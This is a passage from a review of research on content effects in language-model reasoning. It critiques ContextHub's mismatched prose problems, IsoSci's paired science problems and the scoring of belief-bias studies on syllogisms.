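In the prose version, the last rule concludes that there is enough information to update the probability distribution. The problem then negates a different statement, that the posterior gives an improved estimate of the parameters. No rule connects the two, so a careful reader has to answer that it can't be determined. Even if that sentence were corrected, the premises would still oddly imply both that nobody has specified a prior and that the prior is uniform. This is harmless in the letter version, because "wqeq" and "ttjmx" have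 nothing to do with each other.

In a level 4 problem about a gymnast called Sophie, two variables have the same sentence, "Sophie cannot practice her beam routine". Both happen to be false, so they don't conflict. Two other variables have nearly the same sentence, that Sophie needs to prepare new skills, but the formula makes one true and the other false. The finished story avoids this contradiction by replacing one of the sentences with one about whether Sophie fuelled properly before practice. The story also omits the last rule, so nothing in it would lead Sophie to consider withdrawing from competitions, although the question starts from the fact that she is not considering it. The formula implies that the balance beam is set up properly, but a reader can't determine this from the story.

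Other slips change the reasoning steps but not the answer. In a level 3 problem about an opera, the tenor remembers his lines and the performance goes smoothly according to the formula, but in the prose he forgets them and it doesn't go smoothly. The prose also concludes that there were no technical difficulties because the costumes weren't late and the sets didn't malfunction. This doesn't follow, since the rule was only that late costumes or faulty sets cause difficulties, and the formula leaves open whether there were any. In a level 4 problem about exercise, several variables stand for sentences containing "not", and the prose gets some of them backwards. For example, "Sue did not do pull-ups yesterday" is false in the formula, but in the prose Sue skips pull-ups.

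Four of the eight prose problems in the appendix depart from their formulas, two of them in ways that change the answer. This is hard to reconcile with the annotators' finding of a perfect match at levels 2 and 3, though they may have checked only that each story had roughly the right structure. Eight problems are too few to estimate how common such faults are in the whole set. Faults that change the answer would penalise strict reading, because a model loses the mark if it answers N/A over a missing link instead of assuming the link the writer intended.

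GPT-4o's errors are consistent with this. Hua and colleagues sorted 970 of its errors at levels 1 and 2 into four types:

| Type of error | Share |
|---|---|
| "Laziness and shallow thinking", often an answer of N/A | 37.11% |
| Weak grasp of the contrapositive (from "if p, then q" to "if not q, then not p") | 25.48% |
| Failure to reason against known facts | 24.94% |
| Inconsistent use of basic rules, such as those for "or" | 12.47% |

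N/A is the correct answer to the Bayesian problem, so some of the answers that look lazy may come from accurate reading. The paper's example of a failure to reason against known facts is also flawed. Its rule is that if the oceans are warming or humans are emitting large amounts of greenhouse gases, global temperatures will rise. In the problem, the statement "global temperatures are not rising" is false, and the question is about the emissions. Hua and colleagues give False as the correct answer, but it should be N/A. If it is false that temperatures are not rising, then they are rising, and the rule doesn't let us infer the cause from the rise. GPT-4o's answer, True, was also wrong, and may well have come from knowledge of the real climate.

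### Other things that change with the wording

Even a faultless story would differ from its abstract version in more than vocabulary. The abstract version has brackets and an arrow that show exactly how the parts of a rule fit together, while in prose the reader has to work this out from the grammar. If GPT-4o does better with strings, it could be because it handles logical notation well rather than because it ignores the subject matter. An intermediate version such as "If vxkgr or caunc, then ybyz", which keeps the English grammar but removes the subject matter, would help to tell these explanations apart. Comparing it with the formula would show the effect of notation, and comparing it with the mountain problem would show the effect of the words.

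The question also changes, from "What is the value of caunc?" to "Can it be determined if powerful erosional forces have shaped the land?" The literal answer to the second question is "yes", since one can determine that they haven't, but the answer key is False. A plain "no" would match the key, but it could also mean that the matter can't be determined, which is a different answer. Asking the model to reply True, False or N/A reduces the confusion, but it's still unclear whether the reply should be about the erosion itself or about whether it can be determined.

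Deductive problems raise a similar difficulty with "if". In half of the ten level 1 formulas, the condition of the rule isn't met, and the answer is N/A. A model that takes "if" to mean "if and only if", as people do with the promise about mowing the lawn, answers False, which is wrong according to the answer key. If it did this on every such problem, it would score at most 50 at level 1, even if it got the rest right. But none of the four error types describes this mistake, so GPT-4o may not have made it often.

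The order of the statements can matter even when the problems contain no real words. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 (June 2023 version) the same kind of backward-running problems with the rules in different orders. At their second level of difficulty, it got 78.8% right when the rules ran from the leaves to the root, and 48.5% when they ran from the root to the leaves. So if the writer of a story reorders the statements, that alone could change the score.

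Hua and colleagues checked one surface feature, problem length. They plotted the scores of four Qwen models against it and saw no consistent relationship. But each point on their graphs covers all problems shorter than a given length, so long problems are always mixed with short ones, which would tend to flatten any trend.

### Differences between subjects

Mathematics and philosophy were the hardest subjects overall, and "People and self" was the easiest. Hua and colleagues attribute this to a need for "deep logical structuring and abstract reasoning" in the hard subjects, but that can't be right if the design worked, because every subject uses the same formulas. Mathematics may instead be harder because its statements already have logical relations to one another. Inventing three independent facts about a person is much easier than finding six statements about prior and posterior probabilities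 that can be true or false in any combination, as the formula requires. IsoSci, a benchmark that moves problems from one science to another, has the same difficulty.

Some of the differences may also be noise. Each subject has only 50 deductive problems at level 1, so luck on a few of them can move its score by several points. Technology was GPT-4o's best subject at level 1 (89.5) and its worst at level 3 (45.8). LLaMA-3.1-405B scored 72.1 on the same level 1 technology problems. Hua and colleagues found many statistically significant differences between pairs of categories, especially between strings and prose. The 11 subjects and the abstract version make 66 pairs, so about three would pass the usual threshold by chance for each model and type of problem.

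### Training on strings and training on stories

Hua and colleagues also used ContextHub to fine-tune models, that is, to train existing models further on examples of a task. They trained one copy each of three Qwen1.5 models and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,280 problems in strings, and another copy of each on 1,280 problems in prose. The copies trained on strings did well on strings but much worse on prose, especially at the higher levels. The copies trained on prose improved on both. GPT-3.5 Turbo became nearly perfect on prose at levels 1 and 2.

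Variety of subject matter doesn't explain the advantage of prose. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well when the researchers trained it on a single subject as when they mixed subjects, and sometimes better. In the 2024 version, Hua and colleagues report an exception at level 4, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly worse on prose after training on prose than after training on strings. They suggest that the logical pattern in very complex problems may be easier to pick out from strings.

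These results do not show that the models learned to reason about new problems, because the training set included about five versions of every formula and the test used the same 256 formulas. A model could have learned which answer goes with which pattern. It could also have learned the writer's habits, such as using "can it be determined" to mean "is the statement true". That would help it with prose but not with strings. Performance on strings may have improved because the training taught the models when to answer N/A, which matters in both versions.

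Hua and colleagues answer some likely objections in their limitations section. They accept that their stories are simpler than real language, and regard them as a step between pure symbols and uncontrolled text. They chose simple rules on purpose, because it is more striking if a model can apply a basic rule in strings but not in a story. They respond to the worry that a model could exploit the templates by saying that fine-tuning doesn't close the gap between abstract and richer problems. This is true of training on strings, but it is hard to reconcile with GPT-3.5 Turbo's near-perfect scores after training on prose. None of these replies addresses the stories that don't match their formulas, which are the more serious problem for the paper's conclusion.

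### Newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of the full comparison on the strongest models of 2026. In *Reforming the Mechanism*, Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ContextHub to study how to correct a model's faulty inference patterns, but they used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Before correction, it scored 60.7, 53.2 and 45.1 at levels 1 to 3. They also compared reasoning from the premises with recalling one of them, and accuracy on the reasoning questions was on average only 10% lower. If models often can't recall a premise, many of their wrong answers may have little to do with inference.

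Larger models now apply the basic rules reliably in everyday English. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested four open models from 2025 that work through a problem before answering. All were nearly perfect on modus tollens and on modus ponens, the step from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". Where everyday and textbook readings differ, the models tended to follow the textbook. For example, they almost always accepted that "2 + 2 does not equal 5" implies "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Such models would probably read ContextHub's rules the way its answer key does. But each argument in this test takes a single step, so we can't infer from the results how well the models would handle the 14 rules about Sophie.

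Reasoning before answering also seems to weaken the influence of prior knowledge. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested models on transitive inference, which means inferring that A ranks above C after learning that A ranks above B and B above C. Some problems used real rankings, such as US states by population, either in the true order or reversed. When the models had to answer immediately, they did better with the true order. When they could reason first, their accuracy on the reversed order recovered, and items further apart in the ranking took more reasoning.

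The subject still makes some difference. *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of problems about which things have which properties, found that scores varied between four topics even when the logical structure was identical. The models it tested include Claude Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek's models did worst on mathematics, as several models had on ContextHub. QMFOL's researchers checked more carefully that the prose matched the formulas. They translated each formula into English and the English back into a formula, to catch changes of meaning. This step would probably have exposed the Bayesian problem. Two errors can cancel out in such a check, so they also inspected 50 problems by hand and found no mismatches. Faulty prose is therefore a less likely explanation for the differences between topics in QMFOL, although a clean sample of 50 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

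## The same solution in two sciences (IsoSci)

ContextHub's stories are meant to state every rule the reader needs, but most science problems leave some out. One problem is to find the pH of a weak acid solution from the acid's concentration, 0.10 moles per litre, and its dissociation constant, 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. A reader may fail because they don't understand the terms, don't know the missing formula, or make a mistake when applying it.

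Domain vocabulary, the terms a field uses, is easy to confuse with domain knowledge, the facts, formulas and constants a reader has to supply. The drug names in the furosemide argument are only vocabulary, because the premises state how they are connected. The acid problem doesn't state the formula it needs, so treating its terms as letters doesn't help. Vocabulary and knowledge overlap somewhat, since a reader who fully understands "pH" already knows that it is a logarithm.

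*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents 144 pairs of problems built to separate knowledge from inference. The problems in each pair come from different sciences but are supposed to have the same solution structure. In one pair, one problem is about an acid and the other asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of ideal gas that fill 49.2 litres at 300 K. In both, the solver recalls a formula, substitutes the values and computes the answer.

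### Making the pairs

A knowledge atom is a formula, constant or named entity that a problem requires. Two problems form a pair if they belong to different sciences, have the same type of structure and share no atoms, and if swapping each atom for its counterpart turns one solution into the other. If a model solves only one problem in a pair, Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute the difference to missing knowledge. But the atoms include named entities, which are partly vocabulary, as well as formulas, which are knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether the model lacked a fact or didn't recognize a word.

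The original problems came mostly from three existing benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote extra ones for earth science. It also wrote all 429 partner problems. Each problem takes three to five steps, such as converting units or applying a conservation law. Three language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, rated each pair from 1 to 5 on whether the logic matched, the knowledge was separate, the difficulty was similar and the problems were complete. A pair passed only if every rating was at least 3.5. Of the 217 pairs that passed, the researchers kept 144, spread evenly over the six pairings of physics, chemistry, biology and earth science.

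Two annotators with doctoral-level training checked 50 candidate pairs. Where they agreed with each other, they rejected one of the 17 pairs the models had accepted.

### Counting gains

Each comparison is between a reasoning configuration and a standard one. The two are either the same model with thinking switched on and off, or a model trained for long reasoning and an ordinary one from the same developer. Every model was prompted to think step by step, so the standard configurations also reasoned in writing, and each comparison is between more and less reasoning.

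A gain is a problem that the reasoning configuration gets right and the standard one gets wrong. Let k_s be the number of pairs with a gain on the original problem only, k_t the number with a gain on the partner only, and k_b the number with gains on both. Then

p_know = (k_s + k_t) / (k_s + k_t + k_b)

Here is an invented example with six pairs. Each cell gives the standard result, then the reasoning result.

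| Pair | Original | Partner | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong, right | wrong, wrong | k_s |
| 2 | right, right | wrong, right | k_t |
| 3 | wrong, right | wrong, right | k_b |
| 4 | wrong, right | right, wrong | k_s |
| 5 | right, right | right, right | nothing |
| 6 | right, wrong | right, right | nothing |

So k_s is 2, k_t is 1 and k_b is 1, which makes p_know 3/4, or 75%. Abdaljalil and colleagues would call three of the four gains knowledge-dependent. But in pair 2 the standard configuration had already solved the original, so a gain on both problems was impossible however much the reasoning improved. They acknowledge this and describe p_know as an upper bound. The measure also ignores losses, such as the one in pair 6.

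The real results come from models of 2024 and 2025. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows what p_know would be if each comparison had the same number of gains, scattered at random.

| Comparison | Gain on one problem | Gain on both | p_know | p_know at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on and off | 17 | 2 | 89.5% | 97% |
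| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking on and off | 8 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 100% | 99% |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 77.8% | 97% |
| All | 63 | 6 | 91.3% | 97% |

Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that on short science problems, reasoning at answer time works mainly as "extended knowledge retrieval". They argue that it helps a model find the relevant facts but doesn't improve the procedure the model applies to them.

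### Chance and noise

The last column undermines that conclusion. QwQ-32B gained on 15 of the 144 originals and 7 of the 144 partners. If those gains were independent, we would expect about 0.7 pairs (15 × 7 / 144) to have gains on both problems. Nearly all gains would be one-sided because gains are rare. QwQ's 77.8% is well below what chance would give, although Abdaljalil and colleagues describe it as well above chance. Across all five comparisons there were six two-sided gains, against about two expected by chance. This is slight evidence for the shared improvement in reasoning that they argue against, but it could also arise because the problems in a pair tend to be equally difficult.

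Many of the gains may be noise. With thinking on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed with thinking off, but missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 8 and lost 9. The thinking switch may have had no effect on Gemini. According to Google's product documentation page *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, version 2.5 was the first Flash model with thinking, and Google (2025) introduced it as the company's first model that let developers turn thinking on or off. (The Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking tested on LogiEval was a separate model.) If the switch had no effect, the two configurations were identical, yet p_know was still 100%.

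The accuracies are also suspiciously low. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 29.8% with thinking and 24.2% without, which is no better than guessing. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 68.4% and 54.6%. Answers in that report could be up to 32,768 tokens long, whereas Abdaljalil and colleagues limited them to 8,192. On IsoSci, almost a third of Qwen's answers were unusable in each mode. Excluding those problems raised its accuracy from 37% to 54% but hardly changed p_know, which is expected because p_know stays high whenever gains are scattered.

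Marking errors may explain why o3-mini scored only 36.8% on IsoSci, against GPT-4o-mini's 61.5%. A length limit can't explain it, because only 12 of o3-mini's 288 answers were unusable. The marking program looked first for the words "Final Answer" in bold, and if several other patterns also failed, it took the last number it could find. That would hurt a model that wrote its answers in plain type, especially in subjects full of numbers. On questions from MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, o3-mini trailed GPT-4o-mini by 28 points in physics and 7 in biology, which fits this explanation. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, o3-mini leads GPT-4o-mini by 8.5 points on a corrected version of MMLU. Abdaljalil and colleagues estimate from manual checks that marking errors affected fewer than 3% of cases, but it is hard to see how else o3-mini could have done so badly.

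### Are the paired problems equal?

Better runs would not fix the pairs themselves. Abdaljalil and colleagues print three, and none is equal in everything but knowledge. The gas problem takes multiplication and division:

P = nRT / V = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atmosphere

The acid problem takes a square root and a logarithm:

pH = −log √(1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.10) ≈ 2.9

Both fit the description "recall, substitute, compute", but a model could know both formulas and be worse at logarithms.

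In another pair, liquid flows at 18 m/s where a pipe is 2 cm across, and the question is how fast it flows where the pipe is 3 cm across. The area grows with the square of the diameter, so the answer is 18 × (2/3)² = 8 m/s. The other problem is about gas passing through a membrane. It gives the areas directly, as 4 and 6 cm², so no squaring is needed and the flux falls from 0.12 to 0.12 × 4/6 = 0.08. One of the wrong options for the pipe problem is 12 m/s, which a model would get if it forgot to square. If thinking longer led a model to catch that mistake, its score would improve only on the pipe problem, and p_know would count an improvement in reasoning as knowledge. The two problems also rest on the same principle, that the amount passing one point each second must also pass the next.

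The third pair tests statistics rather than science. The original, labelled physics, gives the mean and standard deviation of people's oxygen intake and asks for the probability that the average of 47 people falls in a certain range. The partner asks the same question about 36 salt solutions. Both need the central limit theorem, a statistical result about averages, so they don't require different knowledge. The partner's answer key is also wrong. The partner's range runs from 2 standard errors below the mean to about 1.29 above it, which gives a probability of about 0.878, but the key repeats the original's answer, 0.6247. A model that solves both problems correctly is marked wrong on the partner. The judges had to say whether each answer seemed correct, but the rule for accepting pairs used only their four ratings.

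Careful editing could correct the key and put diameters in the membrane problem, but the two main requirements would still conflict. Problems with exactly the same calculation often rest on the same idea, as when a radioactive sample and a drug in the blood both halve every six hours. Someone who understands half-lives in one case can solve the other. If the laws are unrelated, as with gases and acids, the calculations usually differ too. ContextHub had a related difficulty because some subjects suited its formulas better than others. A pair can be close enough to be useful, but a different result on its two problems doesn't show that knowledge caused the difference.

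### Supplying the facts

A more direct approach is to keep the problem and supply the missing facts. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted general facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on science questions and put them in the prompts of smaller models. They compared two ordinary models with copies they had trained on worked mathematics that contained no added science. As a baseline, they also gave each model facts from its own reasoning. The table gives accuracy on GPQA.

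| Model | With its own facts | With DeepSeek-R1's facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 47.2% |
| The same, trained on mathematics | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| The same, trained on mathematics | 36.2% | 53.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's facts helped every model a great deal, so finding the right facts was a serious obstacle. The copies trained in reasoning slightly increased their lead when every model had the same facts, which suggests that the training helped with more than finding facts. On LabBench, a set of biology tasks, the trained Qwen had no lead, so the result doesn't hold everywhere. The supplied facts may also contain hints about how to solve the question, since they come from a strong model's attempt at it.

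Abdaljalil and colleagues' claim that thinking helps recall is better supported. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched thinking on and off in three models and asked questions that mostly needed a single fact. Thinking made correct answers more likely in all three. Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, it answered 26.2% of one set of questions correctly, up from 20.6% with thinking off. Recalling related facts also helped, unless those facts were false. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that frontier models needed thinking to recall 10–20% of facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. These results don't show that thinking leaves inference unchanged.

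### Sorting 24 benchmarks

Another study points the other way. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 benchmarks by what most of their questions require. They called eight knowledge-centric, for mainly requiring recalling or checking facts, and 16 reasoning-centric, for requiring calculation, comparison or combining information. They judged each benchmark by its design, before looking at any results, and treat the groups as two ends of a scale. The reasoning group includes GPQA, although it also requires a lot of scientific knowledge, and QASC is in the knowledge group even though its makers designed it to require combining facts.

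Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the average reasoning score of 14 of the 16 models, by a median of 3.6 points. Knowledge scores rose in nine models, with a median change of only 0.1 points. If written reasoning served mainly to retrieve facts, we would expect knowledge scores to rise more than reasoning scores. But the gains were uneven. Gemma-3-27B rose from 46.7% to 85.3% on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, while its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell by a point. For that model, much of the improvement may come from being able to calculate before choosing an option.

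*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the reverse pattern. Telling models to think step by step slightly improved their recall but didn't help with mathematics. These models had already learned to reason at length on mathematics, so the instruction added little there, whereas most of Wang and colleagues' models had not been trained to reason this way. Which tasks benefit from extra reasoning therefore depends on how much a model already reasons without being told to.

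Wang and colleagues also looked for differences inside the models. At first, activity in the early layers of Qwen2.5-7B seemed to vary between benchmarks, but much of this variation disappeared when they ended every question with the same word. They found a more robust difference by training a simple classifier to predict the correct option from a model's internal state before it answered. In three models, the classifier worked better on two knowledge benchmarks than on LogiQA and MathQA. For Qwen2.5-7B, it beat the baseline by 69 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and by 22 on a biomedical set, compared with 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA. The contrast in that model therefore depends mostly on SciQ.

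Even SciQ scores don't measure knowledge alone. When Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", accuracy on SciQ and MathQA fell by a median of 34.6 points. The drop was significant in every model they tested, with or without step-by-step prompting. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. The models could often recognise a correct answer but were much worse at noticing that it was missing.

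## Syllogisms whose conclusions are believable or not

When a model fails a science problem, it is hard to tell whether its knowledge helped or misled it. With syllogisms, researchers can choose in advance which it will do. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion about three groups of things. Each statement says that all, none or some of one group belong to another, or that some don't. The premises can take 64 forms, and according to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, 27 of them lead to a valid conclusion. A researcher can fill the same form with groups that make the conclusion believable or unbelievable. Since the argument can also be valid or invalid, this gives four kinds of problem.

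In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave 24 students one problem of each kind. The table shows their problems about cigarettes, with "inexpensive" changed to "cheap", and the share of students who accepted each kind of conclusion across four topics.

| Kind | Premises | Conclusion | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
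| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 46% |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | 92% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | 8% |

In the first row, the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The last row has the same premises, but its conclusion doesn't follow because every cigarette could still be addictive. Each pair of premises and each conclusion appears once in a valid argument and once in an invalid one, so neither the premises nor the conclusion alone is enough to determine whether an argument is valid.

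The students were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when they conflicted. In a further experiment with 64 students, the figures were 87% and 48%, and in another with 32 students, they were 97% and 43%. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found the same pattern in 157 people, who also took longer when logic and belief conflicted.

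Evans and colleagues tried to rule out misreading as an explanation. People often take "All A are B" to mean that all B are A, but the premises here use "no" and "some", and those statements mean the same when reversed, so this mistake could not affect the results. People also tend to accept conclusions worded like the premises, which psychologists call an atmosphere effect, but all the conclusions here have the same form. The invalid conclusions still don't follow if "some" is read as "some but not all". In the second experiment, the students usually read the premises in a passage of about 80 words, written like a news article. One group of 16 saw only the premises and showed much the same bias.

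*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found reversal errors and atmosphere effects in language models too. If a test doesn't control for these, a model can get a syllogism wrong for reasons unrelated to belief.

Believability changed acceptance by 84 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 46 for valid ones. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. People may check the logic only when they disbelieve the conclusion. Or they may misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, and accept any believable statement that is consistent with the premises. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues told students twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage. Two-thirds still accepted the invalid but believable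 conclusions, the same share as in the second experiment, so if students misunderstood the question, a fairly plain explanation did not correct them.

### Wason's four cards

The psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, from 1968, shows a content effect even though it has no conclusion to believe or disbelieve. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

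The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if it has no 3 on the back, and the 7 card breaks it if it has a D. Most people choose D but then choose 3 over 7. Turning over the 3 is useless, because the rule doesn't say that only D cards have a 3.

Many more people succeed when the cards stand for drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Given "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", they check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. The two versions have the same pattern of "if" and "not", but people given the letters have to find out whether a rule is true, while people given the drinkers take the rule for granted and look for anyone who breaks it. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the change of task.

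*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of rule more directly, using matching problems about what people must do and about what is certain or possible. Psychologists commonly assume that people find rules about obligation easier, but which kind the models handled better depended on the task. The models showed content effects with both kinds.

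### The first tests of language models

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave language models both the selection task and syllogisms. The version published in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2024 covers 985 people recruited online and five models: Chinchilla, two sizes of PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The researchers wrote new problems to avoid any that the models might have seen in training.

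The selection task used 12 realistic rules, 12 arbitrary ones and 12 with made-up words, such as "If the cards have less gluff, then they have more caft". Everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess was right one time in six. Overall, people did no better than chance. Only the slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance, and only on the realistic rules. All five models did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones, though for two of them the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

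The syllogisms came in 12 sets. Each set had four syllogisms about the same three groups of things, one for each kind of problem. People and all five models were more accurate when belief and logic agreed. As in the 1983 study, this was mainly because they called arguments with believable conclusions valid. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 answered mostly according to the content, while the logic had more effect on the other models' answers.

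Lampinen and colleagues also replaced the names of the groups with nonce words, such as "feps", and reported these results separately. Most models, like the people, leaned slightly towards answering "valid" on these items. Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 leaned strongly towards it, whether or not the argument was valid. Belief in the conclusions can't explain this, because the nonce words have no meaning.

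The scoring method also affected this leaning. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two possible answers, after correcting for how likely each wording was in general. Without this correction, several models called every argument valid. Any measure of belief bias therefore has to distinguish it from an overall preference for one answer.

### A habit that looks like belief

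Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 newer models. They started from 40 syllogisms and made three more versions of each, one with nonce words, one with the premises in the opposite order, and one with both changes. They measured belief bias as

bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

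The average bias was 10.81 percentage points. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.6) had a bias of less than 2 points and an accuracy of at least 99%. At the other end of the range, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias of 46.9 points.

The results for the top four are convincing, because they made almost no errors for belief to explain. The larger figures are much less reliable. A nonce-word conclusion such as "some zimons are not glorps" is neither believable nor unbelievable, but Poddar and colleagues counted all of these as unbelievable. The paper gives only totals, from which one can work out the number of items of each kind:

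| | Believable | Unbelievable | Nonce words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Invalid | 20 | 22 | 42 |

Suppose a model answers "invalid" every time without reading anything. Logic and belief supposedly agree on 82 items (18 + 22 + 42) and conflict on the other 78. The model gets 64 of the first group right (78%) and 20 of the second (26%), so its belief bias would be 52 points, more than that of any model in the study. A model that always answered "valid" would have a bias of −52 points.

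Several of the weaker models strongly preferred one answer. In the next table, the second and third columns show how often each model accepted valid and invalid syllogisms, calculated from the paper's figures. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the bias the model would have had if it had accepted them at those rates regardless of believability.

| Model | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Reported bias | Bias without any effect of belief |
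|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16% | 2% | +46.9 | +43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 9% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 43% | 0% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 87% | 9% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 93% | 54% | −13.7 | −25 |
| Average of all 14 | 75% | 12% | +10.8 | +7 |

Nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's bias could come from its tendency to reject arguments. Believability probably did make Gemma 3 27B more likely to accept a conclusion, because its bias, though negative, was less negative than its high acceptance rate would predict. On average, about 4 of the 10.8 points of bias remain for belief to explain after accounting for these tendencies. Belief can affect only the half of the items that use real words, so its effect on those may be about twice as large.

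Qwen3-Next Thinking is an odd case because it almost never accepted an invalid syllogism but rejected more than half of the valid ones. The scoring may explain this. When a model gave several answers, the program took the majority and counted a tie as "invalid". If none of the answers was readable, that would also have been a tie and so counted as "invalid".

Putting the nonce-word items in a separate group, as Lampinen and colleagues' study does, would remedy this. The 80 items in real words are almost evenly balanced, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have a bias of only 5 points on them.

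Poddar and colleagues also report a score for "natural language understanding", on which the models averaged 56.2%, compared with 81.7% for logic. They conclude that the models are good at formal structure but struggle to judge plausibility. But the score doesn't measure how well the models judge plausibility, because the prompt asked only whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The same answers were then marked against believability, so that "correct" was right if the conclusion was believable. A model that judged validity perfectly would get 82 of the 160 items right on this score, or 51%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 51.7%. Always answering "invalid" would score 76%. The highest score, 73.7%, went to Llama 3.2 3B, which rejected almost everything.

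### Validity and plausibility inside a model

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* uses a better measure of the content effect. The measure is the difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable conclusions, calculated separately for valid and invalid arguments and then averaged. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0. The study tested ten models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 forms. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two of the models when they answered immediately and when they reasoned step by step.

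| Model | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | 100.0 | 60.9 | 67.5 | 98.0 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 98.7 | 93.1 | 86.6 | 100.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate | 97.3 | 60.9 | 90.8 | 97.1 | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 95.3 | 92.5 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 1.4 |

When Qwen3-14B answered immediately, most of its errors were rejections of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. The students in 1983 had the opposite tendency, so the explanations of their behaviour may not apply to models. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the effect in both models. It also seems to reduce a related bias in newer models, a tendency to keep a prior belief when the evidence changes. *DERELAB* (2026) found this bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning, and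 thinking mode suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. A model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers recorded the activations just before the model gave its answer. They averaged them over the arguments the model called valid, then subtracted the average over those it called invalid. The result is a vector that points from "invalid" to "valid" in the space of possible activations. They made a plausibility vector in the same way, by showing the model single conclusions and asking whether they were true.

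The two vectors were similar. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64. Across the ten models and several prompts, the content effect tended to be larger when the similarity was higher. The researchers also added each vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, to see whether the answer would flip. In some of the later layers, the plausibility vector flipped most judgments of validity, and vice versa.

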